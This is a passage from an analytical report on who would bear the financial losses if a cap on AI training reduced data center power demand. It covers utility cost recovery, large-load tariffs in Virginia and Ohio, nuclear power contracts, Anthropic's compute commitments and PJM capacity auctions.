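Georgia Power's new capacity will serve many customers, so there is no single contract term to compare with Meta's. Georgia Power (2026) announced that 32 large customers had committed to about 15,600 MW by April 2026 and that 21 of their projects were under construction. It also asked to procure another 2,000 to 6,000 MW for 2032 and 2033. Three months later, executives of its parent, Southern Company, said that customers had already taken all the new capacity the company had sought in 2025 (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company’s data center pipeline keeps filling up*). Selling to many customers reduces the damage if one of them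 fails, but it helps little against a training cap, which would affect many of them at once.

In August the commission's staff approved the contract for OpenAI's campus in Effingham County, whose 3,200 MW would equal about a third of the certified capacity. *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (Kann and Swartz, 2026) reports that if a data center ends its contract early, Georgia Power may not charge other customers for the shortfall. This protects customers more than Louisiana's termination fee does, and it leaves Southern's shareholders more exposed. But it applies to early termination and would not help with capacity built for customers who never signed.

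Georgia Power has also promised its other customers a share of the gains. In August it announced that it expects large customers to produce savings of about $950 million a year from 2029, or $180 a year for a typical household (Georgia Power, 2026). The savings come from projected revenue, so they depend on the data centers arriving.

### A transmission line for everyone

Transmission lines are harder to tie to a particular customer. Louisiana's commission has approved Entergy's Babel-to-Webre project, about 150 miles of high-voltage line that will cost $1.2 billion and should be finished in 2029. Biz New Orleans describes the project as a way to strengthen the grid and meet growing demand from homes and businesses.

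Shareholders face less risk on a shared transmission line than on a plant built for one customer, because the line's cost is already in every customer's bill. If Meta stopped buying power, the commission would have little reason to call the line useless. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis which found that customers in seven mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states paid $4.3 billion in 2024 for transmission that connected data centers.

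Entergy is also building a $363.5 million transmission line from Mount Olive to Sarepta for the first Meta data center. By November it had acquired only 41 of the 320 tracts of land it needs, Hawkins reports. A cap agreed soon might let Entergy avoid much of that expense, but if the cap came after the line was finished, customers or shareholders would have to pay for the line.

### What the law does when demand fails to appear

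The first legal protection for customers is the **prudence review**, in which the commission asks whether the company's decisions were reasonable given what its managers knew or should have known at the time. A decision that meets this test is prudent even if it turns out badly. Under the Louisiana settlement, Entergy is entitled to "a reasonable opportunity to recover the prudently incurred cost" of the three plants, and the commission will review the actual costs after construction.

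Commissions sometimes rule against the utility. After a ruling on the cost of replacing steam generators at the Waterford 3 nuclear plant, Entergy agreed to refund more than $70 million and cut its annual charges by $9.4 million. These amounts are small compared with the overrun on Waterford 5, which is already about $680 million.

A utility that had committed money before governments began negotiating a cap would have a good defense in a prudence review. Money it spent afterward would be harder to defend, since opponents could argue that it should have stopped or slowed construction. Who paid for a half-built plant could therefore depend on when a cap became foreseeable.

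Many states also apply a **"used and useful" test**, which a plant passes only if it serves customers. A prudent investment can fail it. The leading case is *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1989. Duquesne Light and its partners had cancelled four planned nuclear plants in 1980, and Duquesne's share of the spending was about $35 million. Pennsylvania's commission considered the spending prudent and allowed the company to recover it over ten years. The state's highest court overturned that decision because state law barred charges for plants that were not used and useful.

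The U.S. Supreme Court let that result stand, holding that the Constitution protects a utility against rates that are unreasonable as a whole but does not entitle it to recover every prudent investment. The lost revenue was half a percent or less of what the companies could collect. The court also warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it kept switching between methods so that investors always got the worse result. Utilities therefore depend mostly on state law and their commissions, and only weakly on the federal courts.

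Commissions often compromise when a company abandons a plant. Under the usual form of **abandoned-plant recovery**, customers repay the prudent spending over several years, but shareholders earn no return on the unpaid balance. If a utility recovered $500 million this way over ten years, the payments would be worth about $343 million today at a 7.5 percent discount rate, so investors would lose about 31 percent of the balance. Customers would pay the full $500 million for a plant that provided them no benefit.

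**Securitization** is less harsh on the utility. A state law lets a special company sell bonds that customers repay through a charge they cannot avoid, and the utility gets its money at once. Because the charge is secure, the bonds carry low interest. Repaying $500 million over 15 years at 5 percent would cost customers about $48 million a year. Keeping the plant in the rate base would cost them $79 million in the first year, before operating costs, and less each year after as the plant depreciated. The utility gives up its future profit on the plant but avoids a long dispute over the balance. Louisiana has used such bonds to pay for hurricane repairs.

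South Carolina shows how losses can be split when a large project fails. Two utilities spent about $9 billion building a pair of nuclear reactors at the V.C. Summer site, then abandoned them in July 2017 after their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. South Carolina Electric & Gas, which owned 55 percent of the project, had charged its customers about $2 billion in financing costs during construction, as a 2007 state law allowed.

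In December 2018 the state's commission approved Dominion Energy's takeover of the company and left customers to pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years. Their bills still fell by about 15 percent from their level before the cancellation. Shareholders also lost heavily. SCANA, the parent company, cut its dividend by about 80 percent, and Dominion's original offer included writing off more than $1.7 billion. The other owner, Santee Cooper, is state-owned and has no shareholders, so its customers bore its losses, except for what they recovered in a lawsuit.

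These customers paid more than SCANA's shareholders did, even though the reactors never produced electricity and the company's chief executive later went to prison for misleading the public about them. A utility that had finished a working gas plant on time and then lost its customer because of an international treaty would have a much stronger claim to recover its costs.

### What a utility would lose under a cap

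Companies including Duke Energy, Southern and American Electric Power greatly increased their five-year spending plans early in 2026, according to Good (2026). Analysts at Barclays expected the industry's earnings per share to grow by close to 8 percent a year. Avista and NorthWestern, two smaller utilities with less growth in demand, expected 4 to 6 percent.

A company whose annual earnings growth fell from 8 to 5 percent would earn about 13 percent less in the fifth year than it had planned, but still 28 percent more than today. Shareholders would lose less than this suggests, because they could invest the money the utility no longer needed elsewhere. If they require an 8 percent return and the commission allows 10 percent, never building the $1 billion plant costs them only the profit above their required return, which is about $155 million of the full $775 million over 30 years.

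A utility that expects to recover its costs has good reason to oppose a cap, mostly because of plants it has not built yet. On past spending, its customers may have more to lose than its shareholders, so the utility could tell households that a cap would cost them the savings it had promised. Some evidence supports such promises. Rivera Rivota and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2024, states with faster growth in demand generally had smaller price increases, because fixed costs were spread over more sales. They also warn that new supply now costs more than existing supply on average, which could reverse the effect.

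Entergy has reason to expect a friendly commission. *Tracked changes* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that Larry Hand, an Entergy vice president, twice wrote or suggested changes to commissioners' motions. The day after that report appeared, the commission voted three to one against letting opponents subpoena information about the Meta project's jobs and power demand (McEwen, 2026, *Louisiana PSC kills ruling*). Neither fact proves that Entergy would recover its costs if Meta left, especially since the voters who elect the commissioners also pay the bills.

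Utilities elsewhere have less reason for confidence. PowerLines counted a record $31 billion of requested rate increases in 2025, more than twice the 2024 total. Another count, cited by Rivera Rivota and colleagues, puts requests by investor-owned utilities at $18.2 billion, also a record. PowerLines appears to include the full value of multiyear requests, such as a four-year plan in Florida that began at $9.8 billion and ended at $6.9 billion. Nearly half of the requests in its count were still pending at the start of 2026.

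Levy reports that officials in at least six states have been trying to block rate increases. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, pressed the Philadelphia utility PECO to withdraw its request for a 12.5 percent increase, and Indiana's governor appointed new commissioners to resist increases. AES Indiana had asked for a 10.7 percent return on equity as part of a request for $193 million a year. An Indiana consumer advocate calculated that allowing 8 percent instead would cut the increase nearly in half.

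A commission can make shareholders pay for a plant without declaring it imprudent, by lowering the return on everything the company owns. For a utility with a $10 billion rate base, half of it financed by shareholders, cutting the return on equity by one percentage point costs shareholders $50 million a year. If a cap idled a new plant and bills rose as a result, an angry commission could recover much of the cost from shareholders this way. Utilities that take this risk seriously have a reason to demand more money from data centers before building new plants.

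## What large-load tariffs make data centers pay if they use less power

Utilities usually demand that money through a large-load tariff, a price schedule with special obligations for very large customers. In *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026) counted at least 38 such tariffs established in the United States between 2018 and 2026, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026.

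The study is by the consultancy E3. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, paid for it and reviewed it before publication. The coalition's role matters more for the study's conclusions about household bills than for its count of tariffs, which uses data from another firm, Halcyon, and comes with a list of them. E3 counted tariffs with terms such as minimum payments, exit fees or contracts longer than ten years, and says that including collateral requirements would raise the total.

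### The terms and the risks they move

A data center first signs up for a number of megawatts, called its contracted capacity. The **contract length** determines how many years of revenue the utility can expect. Because a data center fills with computers gradually, the contract usually allows a **ramp period** when it owes less. During that period, other customers carry more of the risk because the utility has already built the equipment.

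A **minimum bill** charges the customer for a share of its contracted capacity whether or not it uses the power. An **exit fee** replaces the payments the customer would have made if it had stayed. **Collateral** is cash or a guarantee that the utility can draw on if the customer cannot pay, so unlike a minimum bill, it covers the risk of bankruptcy. A **notice period** for reducing capacity gives the utility time to find another customer or stop building.

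Virginia has the world's largest data center market, and most of it depends on Dominion Energy. The Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Final Order* (2025) created a new class of Dominion customers, GS-5, starting in January 2027. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved a tariff for AEP Ohio, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), in July 2025. Walmart (2025), which supported that tariff, later filed the Ohio order as an exhibit in a Florida rate case. The order also describes a rival proposal from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition and others, which PUCO rejected. The proposal shows what the customers were willing to promise.

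| Term | Dominion GS-5 | AEP Ohio | Technology companies' Ohio proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 25 MW or more, with average use at least 75% of peak | New data centers above 25 MW | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves a shortage of transmission |
| Contract | 14 years, including a ramp of up to 4 | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8 | Ramp of up to 4 years, plus 8, 10 or 12 |
| Minimum bill | 85% of capacity for power lines, 60% for generation | Up to 85% of capacity | Up to 75–85% of capacity, depending on the contract |
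| Collateral | $1.5 million per MW, up to 70% less with good credit | Half the contract's minimum charges, if credit is below A- | Similar, but only from 75 MW and with an exemption for large cash holdings |
| Leaving early | All remaining minimum charges | Three years of minimum charges, after the ramp and 5 more years | One year of charges after year 5, or nothing after year 7 or 9, depending on the contract |
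| Reducing capacity | 20% free and 30% more if another customer takes it, with 3 years' notice for each | Up to 25%, if another data center takes it | Up to 50%, if another large customer takes it |

AEP Ohio's tariff has no charge for generation because Ohio customers can choose their own electricity supplier, and AEP Ohio delivers the power. Dominion owns power plants. Some of its customers may also buy from competitors, but new GS-5 customers who do will still owe the generation minimum, because Dominion has to plan for the chance that they will come back.

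In Ohio, a data center that ends its contract early saves nothing in minimum charges. It can leave no earlier than five years after the ramp, when three years of the contract remain, and the exit fee is three years of minimum charges. Under the companies' proposal, a customer could have left after year 5 by paying one year's charges.

Both sides in Ohio said they wanted data centers to forecast their needs accurately, but they disagreed about how accurate those forecasts could be. A witness for Amazon argued that data centers have to plan for the worst case, such as cooling on the hottest day, and so normally peak below their contracted capacity. He added that a site's needs could change as designs changed over ten years or more. AEP Ohio replied that it must keep the full contracted amount available, and that its old terms encouraged data centers to reserve more than they needed. PUCO's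 staff similarly argued that the lower minimums in the companies' proposal would reward overestimates.

The state's manufacturers sided with the technology companies, even though the companies' proposal would have covered large factories too. They objected to a utility singling out one industry and asked which would be next. They appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to The Center Square's *Power company's data center tariffs before Ohio Supreme Court* (2026). Scioto Post (2026) reported that the state's consumer advocate filed a brief defending the tariff that month. If the manufacturers win, AEP Ohio could lose its strongest claim on data centers that stop using power.

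### A 100-megawatt customer that draws nothing

Suppose a data center signs up for 100 MW under GS-5, has no ramp period and never draws any power. Dominion would bill it as if it had used 85 MW of distribution, 85 MW of transmission and 60 MW of generation:

monthly minimum = 85,000 kW × (distribution price + transmission price) + 60,000 kW × generation price

The Virginia order fixes these percentages but not the prices, which Dominion files separately. At illustrative prices of $10 a month per kilowatt for distribution and transmission together, and another $10 for generation, the customer would owe $850,000 plus $600,000, or $1.45 million a month. That is $17.4 million a year and about $244 million over 14 years. A customer using its full capacity would pay $2 million a month in the same charges, plus fuel.

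If the customer gave notice on the first day that it wanted to drop 20 MW, its annual minimum would fall to $13.9 million after three years, and the 14-year total would fall to about $205 million. If another customer also took over 30 MW, the annual minimum would fall to $8.7 million, half the original amount.

The collateral would start at $150 million, or $45 million for a customer with the best credit. Dominion returns a fourteenth of it each year. If the data center went bankrupt after five years without having reduced its capacity, it would owe nine more years of minimum charges, or $157 million at the assumed prices. Dominion would hold $96 million in collateral, or $29 million if the customer had started with the best credit, and would have to pursue the rest in bankruptcy court.

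Under AEP Ohio's tariff, the same unused data center would pay for 82.5 MW of delivery once its ramp ended. The tariff counts 15 of the first 25 MW, 85 percent of the next 50 MW and everything above 75 MW. For data centers above about 117 MW, the total is capped at 85 percent of contracted capacity. Smaller data centers would pay for a smaller share of their capacity, and an unused 30 MW site would pay for only 64 percent.

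These payments would soften the effect of a training cap for several years, unless the cap legally excused customers from paying. They would do less for a utility's growth, because a customer could meet its contract in full without ever requesting more power.

### How much of Ohio's queue was real

AEP Ohio's tariff also tested how many proposed data centers had serious backers. In March 2023 the company stopped accepting new data centers in central Ohio while it studied the grid, but let developers join a queue. More than 50 customers asked for over 30,000 MW at about 90 sites. AEP Ohio's peak demand in recent years has been 8,000 to 10,500 MW.

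Once the tariff took effect, a developer had to control its land and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for each engineering study. Requests fell by more than half, to about 13,023 MW at 36 sites, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. AEP Ohio then offered contracts requiring the minimum bills and collateral, and developers signed for 5,642 MW, less than half of the remaining requests and 81 percent less than the original queue.

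The first drop is better evidence of speculation than the second, because even the highest study fee is trivial for anyone who intends to build a data center. Some developers who left at the second stage may have had real projects but preferred easier terms elsewhere, and others may have given up after waiting since 2023. The speculative share of the queue was therefore probably below 81 percent, but still large.

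According to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), the head of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association disagreed, saying that giving up the 30,000 MW figure proved nothing because AEP had used it with the media but never in a planning forecast.

He has a point, but the forecasts AEP did use were also high. In September 2025, AEP (2025) gave PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, a forecast that included 11.1 GW from the data centers requesting studies in Ohio. AEP had counted 85 percent of their 13 GW, to match the tariff's minimum bill. The same method gives 4.8 GW, less than half as much, when applied to the contracts that developers later signed. AEP Ohio says PJM will now plan with the lower number.

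The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, a party to the dispute, reports in *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) that PUCO's staff reviewed AEP Ohio's proposed transmission charges and found that the company had counted some data center demand more than once. The association says AEP accepted the corrected numbers.

Virginia's commission was also cautious when it set Dominion's prices. It counted only data center projects with signed service agreements, or with construction letters that were signed or pending, and refused to assume that all the company's planned spending on data centers would happen in 2026 and 2027.

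A utility would be exaggerating if it blamed a training cap for the loss of its whole queue, because many of those projects would never have been built anyway. But developers in Ohio had signed for another 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, which brings the contracted total to 17,861 MW, well above the company's recent peak demand.

### Whether data centers raise household bills

Utilities promise that new tariffs will protect households, while opponents say households are already paying for data centers. The two sides are often talking about different costs. If data centers pay less than it costs to serve them, other customers make up the difference. Data centers' demand can also raise the price of power for everyone, even if they pay the full cost of their own service.

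Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers. E3 itself had done some of the most favorable work. Its study for Virginia's legislative audit commission found no shift of costs to households or small businesses. Another E3 study, of Amazon sites in four utility territories, found that each site paid an average of $3.4 million more than it cost to serve.

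In 2024, Dominion earned a lower return on investment from the customers who will make up GS-5 than from any other class except outdoor lighting, according to a study cited by the Virginia State Corporation Commission. The return from GS-5 customers was 6.28 percent overall and 3.01 percent on transmission alone. For the large customers who will stay in the old class, GS-4, the returns were 20.75 and 22.41 percent.

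These figures show that households contributed a higher return than the future GS-5 customers did, but not that data centers paid less than the cost of running the system. The transmission figures need some caution because the study split costs using a different method from the one used to set transmission prices. Even so, the overall result makes E3's reassurance look too strong for Virginia.

The commission ordered Dominion to propose other ways of dividing plant costs in its 2027 rate review and transmission costs in its next annual transmission case. Clean Virginia, an advocacy group, criticized the commission for putting off the decision in *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025). Southern Environmental Law Center's *Dominion customers to see rate increase* (2025) welcomed the new class's "much stronger financial requirements." Both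 descriptions are fair, because GS-5 makes data centers commit to paying for more of what they reserve, but the size of those payments depends on how costs are divided.

The evidence of harm is clearer on the second question, even from E3. E3 compared PJM's capacity auctions for 2024/2025 and 2025/2026 and attributed about half of the price increase to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to changes in market rules, power plant retirements and other causes.

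Like Rivera Rivota and colleagues, E3 notes that rates rose less in states where electricity use grew faster, such as Texas and Virginia. But states also differ in their spending on wildfire prevention and in other costs, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of data centers. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study found a similar pattern, except in the PJM region. A Georgia Tech working paper found that, in a sample of counties, rates rose slightly on average after a county's first data center arrived. E3 acknowledges that most of the research is retrospective and that much of it shows only correlation.

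The most likely explanation is that data centers help other customers when a utility has spare capacity and hurt them when supplies are tight. Under a training cap, households in the PJM region might pay less for capacity, while customers of a utility that had just finished building would lose help paying for the construction.

### Costs the tariffs miss

**Capacity prices** are largely excluded from minimum bills. Virginia's commission let Dominion leave PJM capacity costs out of the generation minimum, so a data center that drew no power would not contribute to those costs through its minimum bill, even if Dominion had already bought capacity expecting to serve it.

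The parties to Ohio's 2025 tariff set aside a related problem. AEP Ohio holds auctions to supply customers who have not chosen a supplier, and data centers that joined this group could raise the price its households pay. In a later case, 26-113-EL-ATA, PUCO acted to keep the cost of supplying data centers out of the default rate other customers pay.

The cost of regional transmission is difficult to charge to a single customer. An Ohio data center that cancels before it is connected must reimburse AEP Ohio for everything the utility spent building the connection. That obligation ends when the project is complete, and afterward only the minimum bill and exit fee protect other customers. The minimum bill depends on the customer's reserved megawatts, not on what a new regional line cost.

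**Power plants that outlive contracts** are a larger problem for Dominion. If a utility depreciated a plant evenly over 30 years, and a customer paid 60 percent of its share for 14 years, the customer would have covered:

60% × (14 ÷ 30) = 28%

Other customers or shareholders would have to cover the remaining 72 percent if nobody else needed the power. The minimum charges continue after year 14 if the data center stays, but it is free to leave.

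Commissions worry about **customers with weak credit** because a technology company can sign through a subsidiary with few assets, as Meta did in Louisiana. According to Utility Dive, PUCO made one change to AEP Ohio's settlement, requiring the collateral to come from the data center or from a financial sponsor that also signed the contract. Ohio requires collateral equal to half of the contract's minimum charges. With a four-year ramp at the minimum rates, that would equal more than five years of payments at full capacity, well above the three-year exit fee. But companies rated A- or better do not have to post collateral, and a rating can fall during a 12-year contract.

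**Older contracts** exempt many of the data centers already using power from the new terms. About two-thirds of the data center capacity under contract with AEP Ohio predates the tariff. AEP Ohio says these customers are exempt for now, but that a pending rate case could change that. The minimum before the tariff was 60 percent according to AEP, or 65 percent according to the law firm Vorys. In Virginia, the 14-year term and collateral requirements apply only to customers who both sign and first take service from January 2027. Data centers that Dominion served before 2016 are also exempt from the minimum charges.

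A training cap would also make the provisions for transferring capacity less useful. They work well when one data center fails and others are waiting for power. If a cap made several developers give up capacity at once, they might find no one to take it, and each would have to keep paying or negotiate a release from its obligations.

Dominion's market-price schedules let some large customers pay wholesale prices for generation instead of the regulated rate. Dominion and the commission's staff agreed that costs can shift to other customers if wholesale prices fall below the regulated rate and too many customers are on these schedules. A cap that reduced demand could contribute to such a shift by lowering wholesale prices. The commission told Dominion to limit participation but did not set a maximum.

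### The federal layer

States cannot close all these gaps, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates wholesale markets and interstate transmission. The governors of the 13 PJM states joined federal officials in a statement of principles calling for faster and more fundamental reform of PJM, according to E3. FERC issued orders to grid operators in June 2026, and the White House and technology companies have made pledges about paying for the power that data centers use. If a customer stopped using power, a pledge would be worth little to the utility unless the customer had also signed a contract containing the same promise.

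## Independent power producers' contracts and who bears the demand risk

An independent power producer has no household customers from whom to recover lost revenue when a data center uses less power than planned. Its loss under a training cap would therefore depend on how much of its output it had already sold, for how long, and to whom.

### What a producer has already sold

If a technology company has agreed to buy the output of a 1,000 MW plant that runs around the clock, the contract fixes most of the owner's income. Without a contract, the owner sells each hour's electricity at the wholesale price, and a drop of $10 per megawatt-hour costs it about $88 million a year.

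The owner also earns capacity payments. According to *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?* (theenergynewsbeat), the price of capacity in the PJM region rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $325 for the year starting in June 2028. For a plant credited with its full 1,000 MW, that raises the annual payment from about $11 million to $119 million, even if the plant runs no differently.

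A cap would reduce wholesale income first, perhaps as soon as governments announced it, although many producers protect themselves by selling part of their output ahead at fixed prices. Capacity income would take longer to fall, because PJM has already held its auctions for the period up to May 2029 and owes the winners the auction prices. Long contracts with technology companies would provide income into the 2040s if the buyers honored them.

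Even a producer with a very large contract can have much of its power uncontracted. Talen Energy owns about 10.7 GW of power plants, and its contract with Amazon covers at most 1.92 GW, or 18 percent. The contract covers closer to two-fifths of Talen's electricity output, because it draws on a nuclear plant that runs far more than the company's gas and oil plants. Talen Energy (2025) told investors that the deal would "significantly decrease" its market risk. That is fair, but more than half of its output would still depend on prices that a cap could lower.

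### Contracts on running nuclear plants

The largest contracts cover nuclear plants that already operate:

| Seller and buyer | Plant | Capacity | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talen and Amazon | Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 MW | 17 years, to 2042 |
| Constellation and Meta | Clinton, Illinois | About 1,121 MW | 20 years, from June 2027 |
| Vistra and Meta | Vistra's nuclear plants in the PJM region | More than 2,600 MW, including planned upgrades | 20 years |
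| Vistra and Amazon | Comanche Peak, Texas | Up to 1,200 MW | 20 years |

Vistra's figures come from World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* (2026). Constellation announced the Clinton deal in June 2025. Clinton's former owner, Exelon, had planned to close the plant in 2017 because it was losing money, until Illinois agreed to subsidize it. Meta's payments begin when that subsidy ends.

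Talen's deliveries to Amazon should reach 840 to 1,200 MW in 2029 and 1,680 to 1,920 MW in 2032, according to Utility Dive. Talen expects up to $1.4 billion a year at full volume, and about $18 billion over the life of the contract. If Amazon took 1,920 MW in every hour of the year, $1.4 billion would work out to about $83 per megawatt-hour. Susquehanna's all-in cost in 2024 was less than $24 per megawatt-hour, so if Talen lost Amazon's business and had to sell at a much lower market price, its profit would fall, but the plant could still make money and Talen would have no reason to close it.

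Amazon also has to pay something if its data centers are idle. It has promised to buy a minimum amount that grows until 2032, and if it buys less, "there's a payment to make us whole," Talen's Cole Moeller told investors, as Power Magazine's *Talen, Amazon Launch $18B Nuclear PPA* reports. The payment depends on the gap between the contract price and the market price:

payment = shortfall in megawatt-hours × (contract price − market price), up to a limit

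Talen keeps the power and sells it to someone else, so Amazon covers only the difference. Suppose Amazon's minimum is the full 1,920 MW, it takes nothing for a year, and its payment is capped at a hypothetical $500 million. The calculation ignores capacity payments.

| Market price per MWh | Talen's market sales | Amazon's payment | Talen's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $1,009 million | $387 million | $1,396 million |
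| $50 | $841 million | $500 million | $1,341 million |
| $40 | $673 million | $500 million | $1,173 million |
| $30 | $505 million | $500 million | $1,005 million |

Talen loses nothing if the market price is $60, but at $30 it loses more than a quarter of its contract income because Amazon's payment has reached its limit. A training cap that idled many data centers would also lower market prices, so the contract could protect Talen least in that case. The federal tax credit for existing nuclear plants grows as their revenue falls, so it would replace a little of the loss until it expires at the end of 2032.

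Amazon accepted more of the risk in this contract than in the 2024 deal it replaced. Under the old terms, Amazon could limit its commitment to 480 MW, and after ten years it would have paid the market price plus a fixed margin, according to World Nuclear News' *Talen sells carbon-free data centre to Amazon cloud company*. Amazon gave up the 480 MW option and in return can send the power to any of its Pennsylvania sites, which would help if a cap left a training campus idle while its other data centers stayed busy.

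The length and size of Meta's contracts do not show how much Meta must pay when a data center is idle. Amazon's contract for "up to" 1,200 MW at Comanche Peak could also have a much lower minimum. Termination rights matter just as much, because a buyer that can leave for a modest fee has little reason to keep paying for power it does not need.

### From AI customers to the power plant

The technology companies that sign these contracts often rent the computing to someone else. Anthropic's commitments are the best-documented example. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* describes a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company expected to spend at least $518 billion with six partners over a decade. About 80 percent of that was non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

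| Partner | Amount | Period | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111.1 billion | April 2026–July 2033 | Anthropic pays any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | May 2026–April 2036 | Similar |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | November 2026–May 2033 | Non-cancelable unless Microsoft breaches |
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | Not reported | Equipment leases, largely non-cancelable |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Through 2029 | Largely cancelable with 90 days' notice |
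| AMD | More than $20 billion | Not reported | Not reported |

The six amounts add up to $518 billion, and the first four make up the 80 percent. If Anthropic needed less computing because of a training cap, it would still owe about $414 billion, unless the law or the contracts excused it.

*Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed more deals since that draft and redacted the total in the public version. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the commitments at $542 billion to $567 billion. Other estimates reach $750 billion or $807 billion by counting more leases and possible spending. The 80 percent figure applies only to the draft. Anthropic's agreements with xAI's owner, SpaceX, have since grown to as much as $120.5 billion, and the amount Anthropic can cancel has also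 grown if the 90-day terms still apply.

The least certain payments in this chain are the first ones, from customers to AI developers. About 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At the end of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $31 billion a year.

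Anthropic is therefore the weakest of the companies in this chain that owe large fixed sums. If demand for its models fell, it would have few other businesses to draw on, while Amazon and Google could rent the same data centers to other companies or use them themselves. Anthropic is not about to default, though. In June it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover those three minimums for about four years if it spent nothing on anything else. Under a training cap, it could also shift chips from training to serving paying customers.

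Talen is protected from much of this because its contract is with Amazon, which would lose money before Talen did if AI demand collapsed. The payments Talen's executives described depend on how much power Amazon takes, whether or not Amazon's own customers pay. Amazon is committed to Talen until 2042, six years after Anthropic's commitment to Amazon ends in 2036. Amazon may not use Susquehanna's power for Anthropic, but the mismatch would exist with any customer on a ten-year contract.

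That protection weakens when an AI developer avoids the largest cloud companies. Anthropic has started leasing data centers from partners that arrange the land and power themselves, and expects to lease more this way. A power producer that sells to one of these partners might depend on a company with a single tenant.

### What a cap would do to PJM's capacity prices

Capacity payments expose the whole industry to demand risk, including producers that have never signed a contract with a technology company. Phillips reports in *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere* that PJM's July 2026 auction bought 138,318 MW of capacity for $16.4 billion. At that volume, every $10 fall in the daily price per megawatt would reduce producers' revenue and their customers' costs by about $505 million a year, before any hedging.

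PJM's independent market monitor, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion to data centers. Phillips cautions that the estimate was preliminary and that Bowring wants a separate auction for data centers. The estimate is still a useful rough guide to what producers might lose if all data center demand disappeared. A training cap would remove much less of that demand, at least at first.

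A small fall in demand might not lower the price, because $325 is a ceiling approved by federal regulators. PJM estimated in a simulation that the auction would have cleared at about $555 without the ceiling. Producers would lose nothing unless demand fell enough to bring that uncapped price below $325.

### The backstop procurement

Even at the price ceiling, the July auction fell 6,831 MW short of PJM's reliability requirement. PJM responded with a one-time purchase of new capacity, the Reliability Backstop Procurement. Plant owners would offer their own prices, and PJM would pay each winner its bid for up to 15 years, with the average limited to $555 per megawatt per day. The plants would have to be running by the 2032/33 delivery year, and owners that missed the deadline would face charges.

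On September 29, 2026, FERC approved most of this design but suspended the plan until February 28, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction* (2026). FERC questioned how PJM would divide the costs among local utility areas, what would happen when a utility left PJM, and how much collateral PJM would demand from load-serving entities, the companies that buy power for retail customers. PJM had asked for $1.5 million per megawatt, which would have covered more than seven years of payments at the maximum average price of about $203,000 per megawatt per year.

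PJM (2026) filed an amended plan on October 29. Under the plan, PJM would accept bids from March 1 to March 28, 2027, and publish the results on May 10. Local utilities would report their expected growth in large loads from summer 2026 to 2028/29, and PJM would divide the cost among areas based on that growth. The collateral rate would be lower, and a load-serving entity that left PJM would still have to pay for the rest of the term. FERC had apparently not ruled on the amendment by the start of December.

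T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’* reports that on October 9 FERC approved a registry of customers that use 50 MW or more, but rejected PJM's rules for data centers that bring their own capacity or agree to use less power before an emergency. In FERC's view, the curtailment rules would have intruded on the states' authority over retail rates.

The purchase could also be tiny. Utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, and analysts at Jefferies think PJM might need as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the maximum average price, PJM would owe about $128 million a year for 630 MW and $1.38 billion for 6,831 MW. Even without a cap on AI, better forecasting may have eliminated most of the new 15-year contracts that producers hoped for.

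If governments agreed to a cap before PJM set its final target in April, lower forecasts could shrink the purchase further. Once PJM signed the contracts, the owners of the new plants would be well protected, because PJM would owe them for keeping the plants available whether or not data centers needed the power. PJM would collect the money from load-serving entities, which would try to recover it from their customers. In areas where the expected data centers never opened, households and other businesses could end up paying.

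The Department of Energy wants to prevent this. It told FERC in October that large loads must pay for the supply they require, and it supported updating forecasts and tracking whether projects enter service (Howland, 2026, *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs*). But PJM bills load-serving entities and has no direct control over retail prices. When PJM first filed its backstop auction plan, it acknowledged that success depended on the states protecting retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). A large-load tariff would help only if its minimum bill included capacity costs, and Dominion's does not.

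Customers across the region could still save money overall. If a cap reduced the ordinary capacity price by about $27 a day, the savings would equal the maximum annual cost of the full backstop. But customers everywhere in PJM would share the savings, while the backstop charges would fall mainly on areas where the most data centers had been expected.

### Gas plants, turbines and fuel

A developer planning a gas plant for the open market spends little until it orders equipment. Once the plant is finished, its owner is in a worse position than Talen at Susquehanna, because fuel makes each megawatt-hour more expensive to produce and the owner still has debt to repay. Lenders may accept that risk if the project has a backstop contract or a hyperscaler's promise.

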